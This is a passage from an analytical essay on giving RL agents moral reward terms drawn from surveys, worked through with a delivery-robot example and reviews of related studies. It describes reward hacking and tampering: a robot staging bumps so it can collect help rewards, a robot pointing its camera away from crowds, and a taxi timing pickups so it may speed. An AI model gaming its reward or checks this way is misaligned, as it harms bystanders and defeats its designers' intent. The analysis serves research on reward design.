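Choosing a weight that guarantees ethical behaviour makes this problem worse. The method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues is designed to produce the policy with the highest ethical return, which here is to help for ever, so a weight high enough to guarantee that policy also guarantees that the parcel never arrives. Their own garbage game avoids this problem because it rewards binning the garbage only once. The ethical return of 2.4 equals a single reward of 10, discounted over four steps.

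### Paying once

The obvious fix is to reward helping only the first time. The designer does this by adding a record to the state of whether the robot has already received the reward. Being at the depot before the reward and being there afterward are then different states, so the robot can choose differently in each.

At λ = 3, helping once and then taking the back streets returns 2.4 + 0.81 × 7.29 = 8.30. Helping once and then driving through the crowd returns 8.23, and leaving immediately returns at most 7.29. So the robot helps once and then takes the back streets, as it does at every λ above 2.85. When λ is between 1.87 and 2.85, it helps once and then drives through the crowd.

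The record has to be part of what the robot observes. If only the reward program kept it, the robot could not tell the two depots apart. Among policies that always take the same action at the depot, never helping would then be best, with a total of 7.29 at λ = 3, compared with 2.4 for helping every time.

Wang and colleagues point out that a one-time bonus can still change which path an agent prefers. For a training aid that is a drawback, but for a survey term it is the purpose. (A potential-based bonus couldn't pay for a loop at all, but it wouldn't make the robot help either.)

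If the robot can earn the survey reward only once per delivery, it gets nothing for helping a second passer-by who drops their shopping, so it drives on. The designer could instead halve the reward for each further act of helping. At λ = 3, the second act would then earn 1.2, less than the 1.39 lost to a two-step delay, so the robot would still help only once. At λ = 4, it would help twice.

Rewarding the robot once per person helped gives it a reason to create accidents, although it seems fairer to the second passer-by. Suppose the robot can bump into somebody new in one step, making them drop their shopping, and then help them in two. Bumping scores 0 if the survey didn't ask about it. Each three-step cycle then yields 0.72λ, and repeating it forever is worth 0.72λ/0.271, or 7.97 at λ = 3, which is more than the 7.29 from taking the back streets.

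A negative rating for the bump prevents the cycle at every weight λ only if it is −0.72 or lower, which is enough to cancel the discounted reward for the help that follows. A rating of −0.5 stops the cycle at λ = 3, but at λ = 10 the cycle is worth 8.12 and the robot again knocks shopping out of people's hands. Respondents who rate bumping and helping in separate questions have no reason to make one rating offset the other.

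A worse version of this problem could arise in the bridge world of *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. A delivery robot there can push people off a bridge into dangerous water, and it ought to rescue anyone who falls in. If a designer set a large bonus for each rescue and a smaller penalty for pushing, the robot could gain reward by pushing people in and then rescuing them. The thesis instead proposes to enforce the duty not to push as a constraint on the robot's actions, so that no rescue bonus could lead the robot to push someone.

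The robot can also collect the same bonus again if restarting clears the record of bonuses already given and the robot can trigger a restart. Researchers call interference with the process that generates the reward "reward tampering", and Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking.

### Where zero lies on the scale

An agent can also collect survey reward for neutral actions, such as waiting, if the designer scores them above zero. Suppose respondents rate actions from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), and the designer uses these numbers unchanged. Neutral is then 3, and the rating for entering the crowd changes from −0.6 to 1.8. Every neutral step adds 3λ to the agent's reward.

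In a task that never ends, this would be harmless, because every policy would receive the same extra 3λ per step, a discounted total of 30λ, and the ranking of policies would not change. This is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential. If Φ is −30λ in every state, the shaping reward is 0.9 × (−30λ) + 30λ = 3λ.

But the delivery task ends when the parcel arrives, and these rewards end with it. The final state keeps a potential of −30λ when it should have 0. The robot therefore collects more of these rewards by taking a slower route, and the most by never delivering the parcel.

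| Policy | Task return | Survey return, codes 1 to 5 | Optimal for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route through the crowd | 9 | 1.8 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.5 | 0 to 0.294 |
| Long route by the back streets | 7.29 | 3 × 3.439 = 10.32 | 0.294 to 0.370 |
| Wait for ever | 0 | 30 | above 0.370 |

Giving the robot a reward of 3λ at every step until delivery ranks the policies in the same order as leaving out that reward and cutting the delivery reward from 10 to 10 − 27λ. At λ = 0.3, the delivery reward is in effect only 1.9, so even a mild objection to the crowd is enough to make the robot take the back streets. At λ = 0.370, it is in effect zero. A designer who tried λ = 0.35 would see the robot take the back streets and might conclude that the survey term worked as intended, but a small increase in λ would keep the robot at the depot permanently. If the designer first subtracted 3 from every code,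 the robot would switch to the back streets at λ = 1.425 and would deliver the parcel at every value of λ.

Shifting the scale the other way favors the shorter route. With codes from −4 (very bad) to 0 (very good), neutral is −2 and entering the crowd is −3.2. The short route then returns 9 − 5λ and the long route 7.29 − 6.88λ. The robot drives through the crowd at every weight, because two extra neutral steps reduce the survey reward by more than the crowd step's lower score does.

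Scores fitted to choices between pairs are particularly prone to this fault because they have no natural zero. A common convention sets the average score to 0. If the questionnaire is mostly about bad behaviour and the average action on it deserves −0.2, this convention raises every score by 0.2. Waiting forever is then worth 2λ, and above λ = 5.56 the robot never delivers.

The 0-to-100 ratings in Wynn and colleagues' experiment did not cause this problem, even though a neutral action earned a reward of 50. This is because their agent always made 1,000 choices and could not prolong or shorten the task.

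### When the predicted scores are wrong

A model that predicts survey scores for unrated situations will score some of them too high, and an agent that maximises the predicted score will tend to find those. Suppose the robot can make 20 harmless gestures at the depot, such as flashing its lights or turning on the spot, each taking one step. Respondents would rate them all 0. The model's predictions are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2.

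The highest of 20 such predictions will be about +0.37 on average. A robot that repeated the gesture with that prediction forever would collect about 3.7λ, which is more than it would get for delivering the parcel if the weight λ is above roughly 2.1. With 1,000 possible gestures, the highest prediction would average about +0.65, and the robot would stop delivering at a weight of about 1.3.

Scoring a harmless gesture too low does less damage than scoring an action too high, because the robot just leaves the gesture out. The model's average error on a random sample of actions is therefore a poor guide, since the robot doesn't pick actions at random. Wynn and colleagues' agent had to choose from ten randomly drawn actions each time, so it could not keep returning to the most overrated one.

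Capping the predictions at +1, the top of the scale, isn't enough, because the robot can still collect up to 10λ by earning a capped score on every step. Rewarding each gesture only once works much better. At λ = 3, each gesture delays the delivery by one step, which lowers the return by about 0.73, so only gestures with predictions above about +0.24 are worth performing. The robot would perform about two of the 20 gestures and then set off.

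Some errors come from limits on what the model can observe. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, tricking the model that computed its reward. If the delivery robot's score depends on how many people its camera records in the square, it can point the camera at the ground as it enters. With nobody in the picture, the penalty is 0 and the short route is worth 9 again.

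Leaving out features that matter can be just as harmful. Skalse and colleagues cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who showed that maximising a reward based on only some of the relevant features can make the true outcome arbitrarily bad. Their proof assumes that each further improvement to a feature adds less value and is harder to achieve. A survey that asked about crowding but not noise might have this problem.

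### Penalties alone

Loops, overrated gestures and a neutral score above 0 all depend on positive scores, so a designer might keep only the negative ones. No policy could then gain survey reward by looping. But the robot would also stop helping, since picking up the shopping would delay the delivery and earn nothing.

When the survey term contains only penalties, doing nothing is often the safest policy. So far, respondents have not objected to the back streets, so the robot could take them without a penalty. Suppose the residents there object as well, and turning into the back streets scores −0.3. The robot then switches from the route through the crowd to the back streets at λ = 5.7, and above λ = 24.3 it never leaves the depot.

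The result is worse if the designer applies the −0.3 to each of the three squares on the long route. That route's survey return is then −0.3 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −0.81, lower than the −0.6 for the crowd. The robot now never takes the back streets, whatever the value of λ. It drives through the crowd until λ = 15 and stays at the depot above that. The designer would have to ask in the questionnaire whether residents mean their answer to apply once per visit or once per square.

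Published studies of this fault are harder to find than studies of loops. A hobbyist's project log, *Problem and Setup*, describes a small robot that receives a penalty for each collision and a reward of zero for driving around. The hobbyist expected the robot to learn to avoid collisions by maximising its total reward. But this reward gives the robot no reason to go anywhere. Driving in a tight circle on a clear patch of floor would earn 0, the highest possible total.

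A learning robot can also get stuck at the depot even when the weights make delivering optimal. Early in training, it incurs penalties on its first steps out, but it receives the delivery reward only at the end of a route. Its value estimates for leaving turn negative while its estimate for waiting stays at 0, so it will stay at the depot unless it keeps exploring.

One remedy is to ask respondents to rate waiting too. If the objection to the back streets counts once, any rating for waiting below −0.03 per step makes the robot deliver at every weight, because waiting forever then has a survey return below −0.3. But somebody has to judge that leaving a parcel undelivered is morally worse than disturbing a street, which seems obvious for insulin but perhaps not for a pair of shoes.

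### What counts as reward hacking

All these cases involve two reward functions: the proxy, which the agent maximises, and the true reward, which expresses what people want. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Formally, writing J₁ and J₂ for a policy's expected return under each function, the pair is hackable if some policies π and π′ satisfy

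J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In their example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms. If each clean room is truly worth 1 and the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because a worse result never scores higher on the proxy, even though the kitchen doesn't count. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. Coarse scoring can also make a pair hackable. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3 but the proxy counts each as 1, cleaning the first two scores higher than cleaning only the third, although the third is worth more than both together.

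A survey term has both kinds of gap, because it scores only some actions and records opinions on a coarse scale. In the cleaning example, a gap is safe if everything the proxy leaves out matters less in total than any single thing it includes. A designer can hardly know whether that is true of the questions a survey leaves out.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. Random policies make the condition this strict. Suppose three policies have true returns of 0, 5 and 10 and proxy returns of 0, 9 and 10, so both functions rank them in the same order. A policy that picks the best of these with probability 0.6 and the worst otherwise has a return of 6 under both functions. This is higher than the middle policy's true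 return but lower than its proxy return, so the two functions disagree about which policy is better. For any finite set of policies, such as the set of policies that never randomise, some less trivial unhackable pairs always exist.

Practically every survey term is hackable by this standard, so hackability is little help in predicting whether a particular robot will go wrong. The definition requires only that such a pair of policies exists, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is conservative. As evidence of how often hacking occurs, they cite experiments by Pan and others, who built flawed proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some experiments the true reward first rose along with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so good behaviour halfway through training is weak evidence of good behaviour at the end.

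*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, calls the earlier condition too restrictive and proposes another, which requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under a reference policy. This excludes proxies that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Reward hacking occurs if the proxy's optimal policy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

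The helping loop meets this definition if we take the robot without a survey term as the reference and assume that only the first act of helping counts towards the true reward. At λ = 3, helping for ever scores 12.63 on the proxy but has a true return of only 2.4, compared with 7.2 for the reference robot, which drives through the crowd. The reference robot's behaviour would not have revealed the proxy's flaw, because that robot never helps anyone, and the proxy and the true reward agree on everything it does. If the reference were instead a robot that stands at the depot and earns 0, helping for ever would count as an improvement.

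*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that the repaired rewards it studies are not hackable, since their optimal policies do at least as well as the reference policy on the true reward. This is a low standard for a moral term. When the moral term is awarded only once and has a weight of 2, the delivery robot picks up the shopping and then drives through the crowd. That policy returns 8.23 on the same true reward, above the reference robot's 7.2, but the people in the square are no better off than before the survey.

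## Whether the new policy makes the tradeoffs respondents endorsed

Even if every loophole is closed, respondents may dislike the route the robot takes. They rated acts one at a time, but the robot trades a discounted total of those ratings against the delivery reward, at a rate nobody asked them about. They could therefore reject the policy while still agreeing with every rating they gave.

Respondents also never approved adding their scores together. Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur (2021), in *Immune Moral Models?*, mention acts that do harm only when enough people do them, such as picking flowers in a public garden. Respondents who picture one robot crossing the square might rate that 0 and still object to two hundred crossings a day, even though the scores for those crossings would also total 0.

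### How far the robot will go to avoid the crowd

At λ = 3 the short route is worth 7.2. An n-step detour is worth 10 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, which is 7.29 for four steps and 6.56 for five, so the robot takes a detour only if it is four steps or fewer. If roadworks made the back streets one step longer, the robot would drive through the crowd.

Suppose respondents think a six-step detour is reasonable. That detour returns 5.905, so the weight has to be at least (9 − 5.905) / 0.6, or 5.16. The same calculation gives the lowest weight for other detours, shown here for two discount factors.

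| Longest detour the robot should accept | Lowest weight, γ = 0.9 | Lowest weight, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 2.85 | 0.33 |
| 5 steps | 4.07 | 0.49 |
| 6 steps | 5.16 | 0.65 |
| 7 steps | 6.14 | 0.81 |
| 12 steps | 9.77 | 1.58 |
| 27 steps | 13.92 | 3.67 |
| Any length | 15 | 16.5 |

Large weights need to be chosen carefully. With γ = 0.9, the robot will drive up to 27 steps to avoid the crowd at λ = 14, but it will drive any distance at λ = 15, because the short route is then worth nothing.

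Engineers often choose γ for how well the agent learns, but it also changes the moral tradeoff. With γ = 0.99, the short route is worth 9.9 and the back streets 9.70, so the gap between them shrinks from 1.71 to 0.197 and the critical weight falls from 2.85 to 0.33. If the survey answers and λ = 3 stayed the same, the robot would drive up to 21 steps to avoid the crowd, rather than up to four.

The length of a step matters in the same way. If the engineers split every step in two and kept γ at 0.9, the short route would take four steps and the back streets eight. The critical weight would rise to about 4.18, and a robot with λ = 3 would go back to crossing the square. To keep the tradeoff the same, they would have to change γ to the square root of 0.9, about 0.949.

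Discounting also makes people count for less the later the robot reaches them. Suppose two routes each take four steps and meet equally large crowds, one on its first step and the other on its last. The first route has a survey return of −0.6 and the second −0.44. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a thesis on agents that follow norms, Alcaraz (2026) recommends γ = 1 for violations in tasks that always end, so that the agent doesn't undervalue distant violations, though both agents in his experiments use 0.99. A robot with γ = 1 for the survey and 0.9 for the task would no longer maximise a single discounted sum, so it would have to keep two sets of values.

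### Asking respondents for the rate

The designer could ask for the longest detour the robot should take to stay out of the square. If the answer is six steps, then with γ = 0.9 the weight must lie between 5.16 and 6.14, so 5.5 would work.

Ramanayake and colleagues asked 156 people to imagine volunteering at a Covid-19 vaccination centre, where they could break the schedule and give some doses to local celebrities, who would persuade sceptics to get vaccinated. The people who lost their doses would wait two more weeks. Each respondent gave the highest share of scheduled people they would make wait. The average was 49.8% when those people faced a low risk, 34.7% at medium risk and 22.4% at high risk. Respondents also gave the smallest share of sceptics that the celebrities would have to convince. This averaged 43.6% at low risk, 42.6% at medium risk and 32.8% at high risk, and the differences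 were not statistically significant.

Ramanayake and colleagues conclude that people don't just want the largest total benefit, because someone who did would give all the doses to the celebrities at every level of risk. That seems right if the person thinks each extra dose for a celebrity does as much good as the last. But the averages don't rule out that respondents traded harm against benefit at a fixed rate. If the high-risk group faced about 2.2 times the danger of the low-risk group, respondents accepted the same total harm in both cases, for roughly the same benefit. The scenarios described the risks in words, so we can't check that ratio.

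The study's respondents could only enter numbers from 1 to 100, so nobody could refuse to break the schedule. A detour question modelled on this one should let people answer "never enter the square", which would require a weight of at least 15. Within each group the standard deviation was about 29 points, roughly what evenly scattered answers between 1 and 100 would give, and averaging the detour answers could hide just as much disagreement.

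A single weight may also not fit several answers at once. Suppose respondents rate driving through a memorial service −0.9 and say the robot should go up to 20 steps to avoid one. That requires a weight of at least 8.5, while their answer about the ordinary crowd requires one below 6.14. The likely cause is that the rating scale leaves little room between bad and dreadful.

The detour the robot accepts also grows with the customer's distance. At λ = 5.5, it takes up to four extra steps to avoid the crowd when the customer is two steps away. When the customer is ten steps away by a direct route that also starts with a crowded square, it takes up to 18, because discounting makes the more distant delivery worth much less. If respondents want a limit of four extra steps at every distance, no weight will produce it. The designer could produce it by setting γ = 1 and subtracting a fixed amount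 of reward for each step.

The designer could correct the penalty for the memorial service by basing penalties directly on the detour answers instead of the ratings. Penalties of 3.3 for the crowd and 7.7 for the service would match both answers. If respondents want shorter detours for insulin than for shoes, the designer can raise the reward for delivering insulin. Ratings would then be useful mainly for acts that have no detour answers.

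This still assumes that people judge by adding up separate considerations, and many apparently don't. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, asked 21 people what makes an apple-picking agent in a small grid world respectful. The participants used a total of 12 features, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and most combined them through priorities and conditions. Some features concerned the order of events, such as collecting garbage before apples. A score for each act can't express such a rule unless the state records the agent's history.

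### A car trained on two people's choices

A designer can also learn the reward from choices between outcomes, though someone still has to choose its weight. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 scenarios for *The Ethical Decision Head* in which a self-driving car can't brake in time and has to keep its course or swerve left or right. A codebook gives the correct action under two moral theories. The utilitarian answer is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians. The Kantian answer is always to keep course, so the researchers use that condition only to check that training works.

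Separately, two people from a college population, with no formal training in these theories, compared pairs of outcomes and picked the more ethical one. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these choices to produce a learned reward. In the first training setup, the car's reward was 0.3 times a basic safety reward plus 0.7 times the learned one. In the second, the researchers removed the learned reward and trained the car on the simulated environment's own reward.

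The utilitarian car agreed with the codebook in 42.5% of the 40 test scenarios when it used the learned reward, while accuracy without that reward peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues report that the car with the learned reward chose self-sacrifice over saving the most pedestrians in about half the scenarios. They conclude that the raters had rewarded apparent heroism instead of outcomes, and that the car had accurately learned this preference.

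A policy that collapsed during training would explain the results at least as well as a learned preference for self-sacrifice. The car trained on the raters' choices never swerved left, although that was the correct action in 100 of the 200 scenarios. A consistent preference for self-sacrifice would be unlikely to rule out swerving left every time, unless the scenarios happened to be laid out that way, so collapse seems more likely. One of the paper's captions attributes the result to a reward model that overfitted to noise in the raters' preferences, which is hard to reconcile with a faithfully learned preference. A count of how often the two raters chose self-sacrifice would be better evidence of their preference than the car's behaviour.

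The two accuracy figures aren't quite comparable either. The 42.5% is 17 correct answers out of 40 at the end of training, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The 90.3% is the highest point on a training curve, and it can't be the result of scoring 40 answers as right or wrong.

The study shows that a car trained partly on people's choices can behave very differently from what a written principle prescribes. It doesn't show whether the raters would endorse the car's tradeoffs, because it measures accuracy as agreement with the codebook. One could test that by comparing the car's choices with the raters' own choices in new scenarios. Mbrice and colleagues say their findings concern these two raters and may not generalise.

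The weight of 0.7 also works differently from the robot's λ. The researchers rescale the learned reward to a standard spread and cut it off at ±3 before applying the weight, so adding more extreme scenarios would change how much a given preference counts. Each scenario is also a single decision, so the car never has to trade a bad act now against a reward several steps later.

### Whether a survey can set a moral standard

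Mbrice and colleagues treat the codebook as correct and the raters as biased, but one could equally take the raters as the standard and conclude that they reject the codebook's theory. Noothigattu and colleagues, who built the voting system from Moral Machine data, take roughly this second view. They hold that where people agree on no moral principle, a designer can aggregate their opinions instead. The robot has to take some route, and without a survey the designer would choose it based on their own opinion.

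In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) objects that this makes survey data a stand-in for moral facts. Scoring a car by how often it agrees with the average respondent measures only that agreement. He considers dilemmas an especially poor source for such a score because they are designed to have no right answer. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in a discussion of abortion, to explore why people find it permissible to cause a death in one case and not in another. Philosophers use such cases to find out which features of a situation people's intuitions depend on.

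Someone who thinks there are no objective moral facts can reply that social acceptability is the closest thing to ethics a machine could aim for. LaCroix grants this but calls it beside the point. He objects that researchers often believe, and tell others, that they are measuring ethics when they are measuring opinion. Over time the measure replaces the concept, and a company could advertise a car as ethical because it scores well.

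This objection is strong against calling the delivery robot moral, but weaker against using the survey term at all. A designer who says openly that λM makes the robot more acceptable to the people it meets hasn't confused acceptability with morality. The point about dilemmas is also much weaker here, because driving into a crowd to save two steps is not a dilemma in the philosopher's sense.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) argue in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that inferring duties from opinions commits the naturalistic fallacy, because no valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. "Few people are honest" doesn't imply that dishonesty is ethical. Similarly, a mean rating of −0.6 doesn't imply that the robot ought to keep out of the crowd.

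The argument becomes valid with an extra premise, such as that machines ought to reflect people's observed preferences and values. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject that premise because people regularly cheat, and whole societies have condoned slavery. The designer could filter out the bad opinions, but choosing which ones to remove is a moral judgment that needs its own justification. For example, Kim and colleagues argue that leaving race out of Moral Machine's scenarios makes it a poor description of the culture, which does contain racial bias, without making it ethically sound, because nobody has tested the remaining preferences against a moral principle.

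Their own proposal starts with a principle and uses surveys to supply the facts needed to apply it. One of their examples is a car joining a busy road without waiting for a gap. Their principle is to choose the action with the greatest expected benefit. That depends on whether other drivers expect cars to push in, which a survey can find out. Under another of their principles, the delivery robot may cross the square to save two steps only if that reason would still hold if every robot with the same reason crossed too. If the square would then be jammed, crossing is wrong regardless of how people rate it.

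A defender of the survey can offer the narrower premise that a machine should do what the people affected find acceptable when the act does nobody serious harm and reasonable people disagree about it. Slavery is not a counterexample to this premise, because it does serious harm. The premise is still a moral claim, so Kim, Donaldson and Hooker are right that no survey could establish it, but many people would accept it as fair. It doesn't cover a car choosing whom to hit, since that also involves serious harm, but it probably covers a robot in a square.

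Kim, Donaldson and Hooker object to treating opinions as evidence of what is right. They argue that nobody can check whether professional ethicists are usually right without first identifying the correct principles in some other way, and the same goes for survey respondents. But their own principles also need a defence, and they say they don't aim to give a detailed one. An engineer who builds in those principles again relies on one side's view of ethics, which the survey was supposed to avoid.

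### How steady the answers are

A survey is a better guide if people would give the same answers next month or after thinking harder. LaCroix repeats a warning from earlier work that opinions on these dilemmas may be highly volatile over time. At least one of the studies cited for this is about how fairness develops in seven societies. That study is evidence of differences between societies and ages, but it doesn't show that an individual adult's opinions would change over time.

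Blair and colleagues give more direct evidence. They had a language model discuss examples of the agent's behaviour with each participant, guess at the person's reasons and suggest features they hadn't mentioned. Afterwards, seven of the 21 participants in the apple-picking study had changed their view enough to go back over the examples. In a second study, which used Moral Machine dilemmas, one of nine did. In interviews, several people said their idea of respect had broadened when they met a case that didn't fit it.

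It is hard to say whether the later answers are better. Blair and colleagues think reflection helps people work out what they value, but they also report that the system's suggestions shaped people's definitions, so some of the change may come from the language model. The difference would matter for the robot. If reflection moved respondents from a six-step limit to a four-step one, the right weight would fall from at least 5.16 to less than 4.07.

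Answers also depend on the position people imagine themselves in. Mbrice and colleagues cite research on self-driving cars in which people favoured saving the greater number in the abstract but resisted it when they or their families were at risk. Similarly, a customer who assigns the crowd a value of −0.3 while thinking about a parcel might assign it −0.9 after an afternoon in the square with a pushchair.

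### Forbidding the act

A designer who doubts that any λ is right can avoid choosing one. The simplest way is to forbid the robot from entering the crowd, whatever the reward. This suits respondents who think doing so is wrong and not merely bad.

The drawback is that the ban applies however long the detour is. The robot would drive a hundred steps to avoid the square, and if the square were the only way to the customer, it would never deliver, even if the parcel held insulin. Exceptions help only in cases someone anticipated. Ramanayake and colleagues give the example of a car that can avoid a crash only by crossing a double white line, and argue that nobody can list every such case in advance. The designer also has to decide how many respondents it takes to forbid something.

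A ban can fail in a less obvious way if a separate program enforces it by removing forbidden actions at each step. Alcaraz points out that a legal action can make a later violation unavoidable. For example, the robot might turn into a one-way lane, which is allowed, but the lane ends in the square. Every action then breaks the rule, and a robot that has learned only about deliveries has no basis for choosing the least bad one.

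### Ranking norms above the task

Alcaraz's own agent learns the expected reward and expected violations for each action. It keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one among them with the highest expected reward. His worked example is a self-driving taxi that has to pick up a customer on a city street with a 50 km/h speed limit and a parking spot nearby.

| Action | Task value | Violation value |
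|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

Stopping in the road has the highest task value, but it breaks a parking rule, and driving at 70 km/h breaks the speed limit, so the taxi drives to the parking spot at 50 km/h. Because the violation value includes future violations, this agent could also learn to stay out of the one-way lane.

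With a single sum, stopping would be worth 100 − λ, so any weight above 40 would lead to the same choice. Alcaraz advises against a penalty because an unlimited task reward could outweigh it, but in many tasks the reward is limited. The delivery robot can never earn more than 10, and a weight above 15 keeps it out of the crowd permanently. Ranking is most useful when the designer doesn't know how large the task reward might become.

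Strict ranking can give up a lot of task reward over a tiny difference in violation values, or over an error in the agent's estimates, so Alcaraz adds a tolerance. Suppose three actions have violation values of 0, −0.2 and −1 and task values of 10, 15 and 20. Under strict ranking, the agent picks the first. With a tolerance of 0.3, it keeps the first two and picks the second for its higher task value.

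For the delivery robot, though, no tolerance produces the tradeoff respondents endorsed. Below 0.6, the robot avoids the crowd however long the detour is. At 0.6 or above, it drives through the crowd even if the detour would add only one step. The tolerance limits how much worse an action may be morally, regardless of how much the action helps the task. A rule such as "six steps but not seven" needs an exchange rate between the two. The agent also applies the tolerance separately at each decision, so small lapses could add up over a journey.

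Ranking doesn't stop an agent from gaming the norms either. In one of Alcaraz's simulations, the rule against speeding lapses if the taxi has a passenger in the evening, because the passenger is running late. The trained taxi waited until evening to pick up the passenger so that it could speed without breaking the rule.

### A reward model for each person

The third alternative, from Blair and colleagues, keeps respondents' views separate for longer. It gives a language model the record of each person's conversation and has the model judge new behaviour as that person would. The model judges a whole run instead of a single act, so this method comes closer to testing whether people endorse the policy.

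In the apple-picking study, where people agreed only moderately about what was respectful, these models matched their own person's judgements with a balanced accuracy of 68%. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for respectful and disrespectful behaviour, so guessing gives 50%.) Without the reflective conversation, they reached 59%. One small neural network trained on everybody's pooled answers reached 48%, no better than guessing, so a pooled score would serve hardly anyone in a case like this.

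In the driving study, people agreed with each other more, and the conversation-based models lost their advantage. They were right 65% of the time, while pooled networks were right 77% of the time. The comparison favours pooling, because the pooled networks had 30 labelled examples from each person and the conversation-based models had six. Still, a designer who can collect 30 answers per person may not need the conversations. Neither result is very firm, because there were only 30 participants in all, mostly young and from one university.

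The conversations took about 16 minutes per person in the first study and 18 in the second, so a hundred respondents would need nearly 30 hours. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that querying a language model throughout training can also become too expensive, and suggest having it write a reward function as code, which is cheaper to run but less flexible.

The designer also has to combine the models, and Blair and colleagues don't specify how. Each model returns only yes or no. If 70 of 100 models return yes for the back streets and 40 return yes for the crowd, the designer needs a weight to compare those shares of approval with a difference of 1.71 in task return.

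## What experiments with moral reward terms have measured

The garbage game of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues is small enough that they could calculate the optimal policy at every weight. Most experiments with moral reward terms use larger tasks, where researchers train one agent with the term and one without, then count each agent's good and bad acts. A difference in the counts shows that the term changed what the agent learned during training. It doesn't show that the optimal policy changed, because both agents may still be far from their optimum. Nearly all the results below describe only learned behaviour.

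None of the studies described here adds average survey ratings to the reward for a multi-step task, as the delivery robot's designer does. One study rewards an agent with people's average ratings but gives it no separate task. The others take their moral scores from simulated people, classifiers trained on labelled text, norms and formulas chosen by researchers, or a language model used as a judge.

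### A bonus for acting as people do

In 2018, Wu and Lin proposed ethics shaping, a method that assumes most people behave decently whatever they are doing. Its input is a record of ordinary behaviour, which lists situations and what somebody did in each. These people need not have been doing the agent's task.

The method first turns these records into an aggregated human policy, which gives a probability for each action in each state. For every action, it counts how often people took it and subtracts the average count for that state. With Δ(a) as the result for action a, the probability is

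P(a) ∝ C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions),

where C is the designer's confidence in the data, 0.95 in the experiments. The Δs in a state sum to 0, so the formula simplifies: each extra record of an action multiplies its odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19.

If six of ten people turn left at a junction and four turn right, the formula gives odds of 19² to 1, or 361 to 1, in favour of left. Turning right gets a probability of 0.3%, although 40% of people did it. The formula comes from earlier work on human feedback and assumes that each state has exactly one optimal action, which is a poor assumption for ethics because several actions are often acceptable.

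The method then compares this human policy with the agent's own, which it computes from the current Q-values by giving higher-valued actions higher probability. It measures the difference as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is 0 when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. Whether the agent gets a bonus or a penalty depends on how D compares with two thresholds.

| Who is likelier to take the action | People's probability of taking it | Added to the reward |
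|---|---|---|
| The agent | Below a threshold close to 0 | −cₙ × D |
| People | Above a high threshold | +cₚ × D |
| Any other case | | 0 |

The designer chooses cₙ and cₚ, which serve the same role as the weight λ. D is a single number for the whole state, so the method ignores how bad an action is. If people rarely cut queues or hurt somebody, and the agent is more likely than people to do either, the method penalizes both equally.

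The penalty also changes as the agent learns. Suppose the delivery robot has only its two routes, people enter the crowded square 1% of the time, and cₙ is 1. If the robot currently enters 99% of the time, its penalty is 4.50, which more than cancels the short route's lead of 1.71. If it enters 10% of the time, the penalty is only 0.14 and the short route is better again. Ethics shaping therefore doesn't give the agent a fixed reward function, so the critical weight calculation doesn't apply. The robot's final route depends on how it learns as well as on its rewards.

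The same property is useful for good deeds. The bonus for picking up a passer-by's shopping would fall to 0 once the robot helped more reliably than people do, so the robot could not keep collecting the full bonus forever.

Wu and Lin tested the method on three simulated tasks. In Grab a Milk, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten grid from one corner to the other, with a reward of 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for every other step. The grid holds 16 babies, five of them crying. Moving onto a baby's square comforts a crying baby and hurts a quiet one, but neither affects the task reward. A robot trained with the ethics-shaping bonus crossed fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones than a robot trained by the same algorithm without it. It also comforted more babies than the simulated people it learned from. Those people wandered at random and reacted only to babies next to them, while the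 robot could plan a route past several.

The extra rewards barely affected how quickly the robot learned the task. But the shortest possible route takes 18 steps, and 48,620 different routes are that short, so the robot could behave better by picking another route of the same length. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra rewards could have made it accept a longer one.

The second task, Driving and Avoiding, puts the agent in a car that is faster than the surrounding traffic, on a road where injured cats lie in some of the lanes. The agent loses 20 for a collision and gains 0.5 for driving straight. The shaped agent hit significantly fewer cats, with no significant difference in collisions or task reward. In the third task, Driving and Rescuing, elderly people with dementia replace the cats, and the car rescues them by driving through their position. This is harder because a car can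 avoid a cat in several ways but can reach a person only by moving into that person's lane. The shaped agent rescued significantly more people and had about as many collisions, but its task reward was slightly lower, which Wu and Lin attribute to the extra lane changes.

Driving and Rescuing is the only one of the three tasks in which better behaviour seems to have reduced the agent's performance on the task. That is some evidence that the bonus does more than choose between policies that do the task equally well, though it is evidence about learned behaviour rather than the optimal policy.

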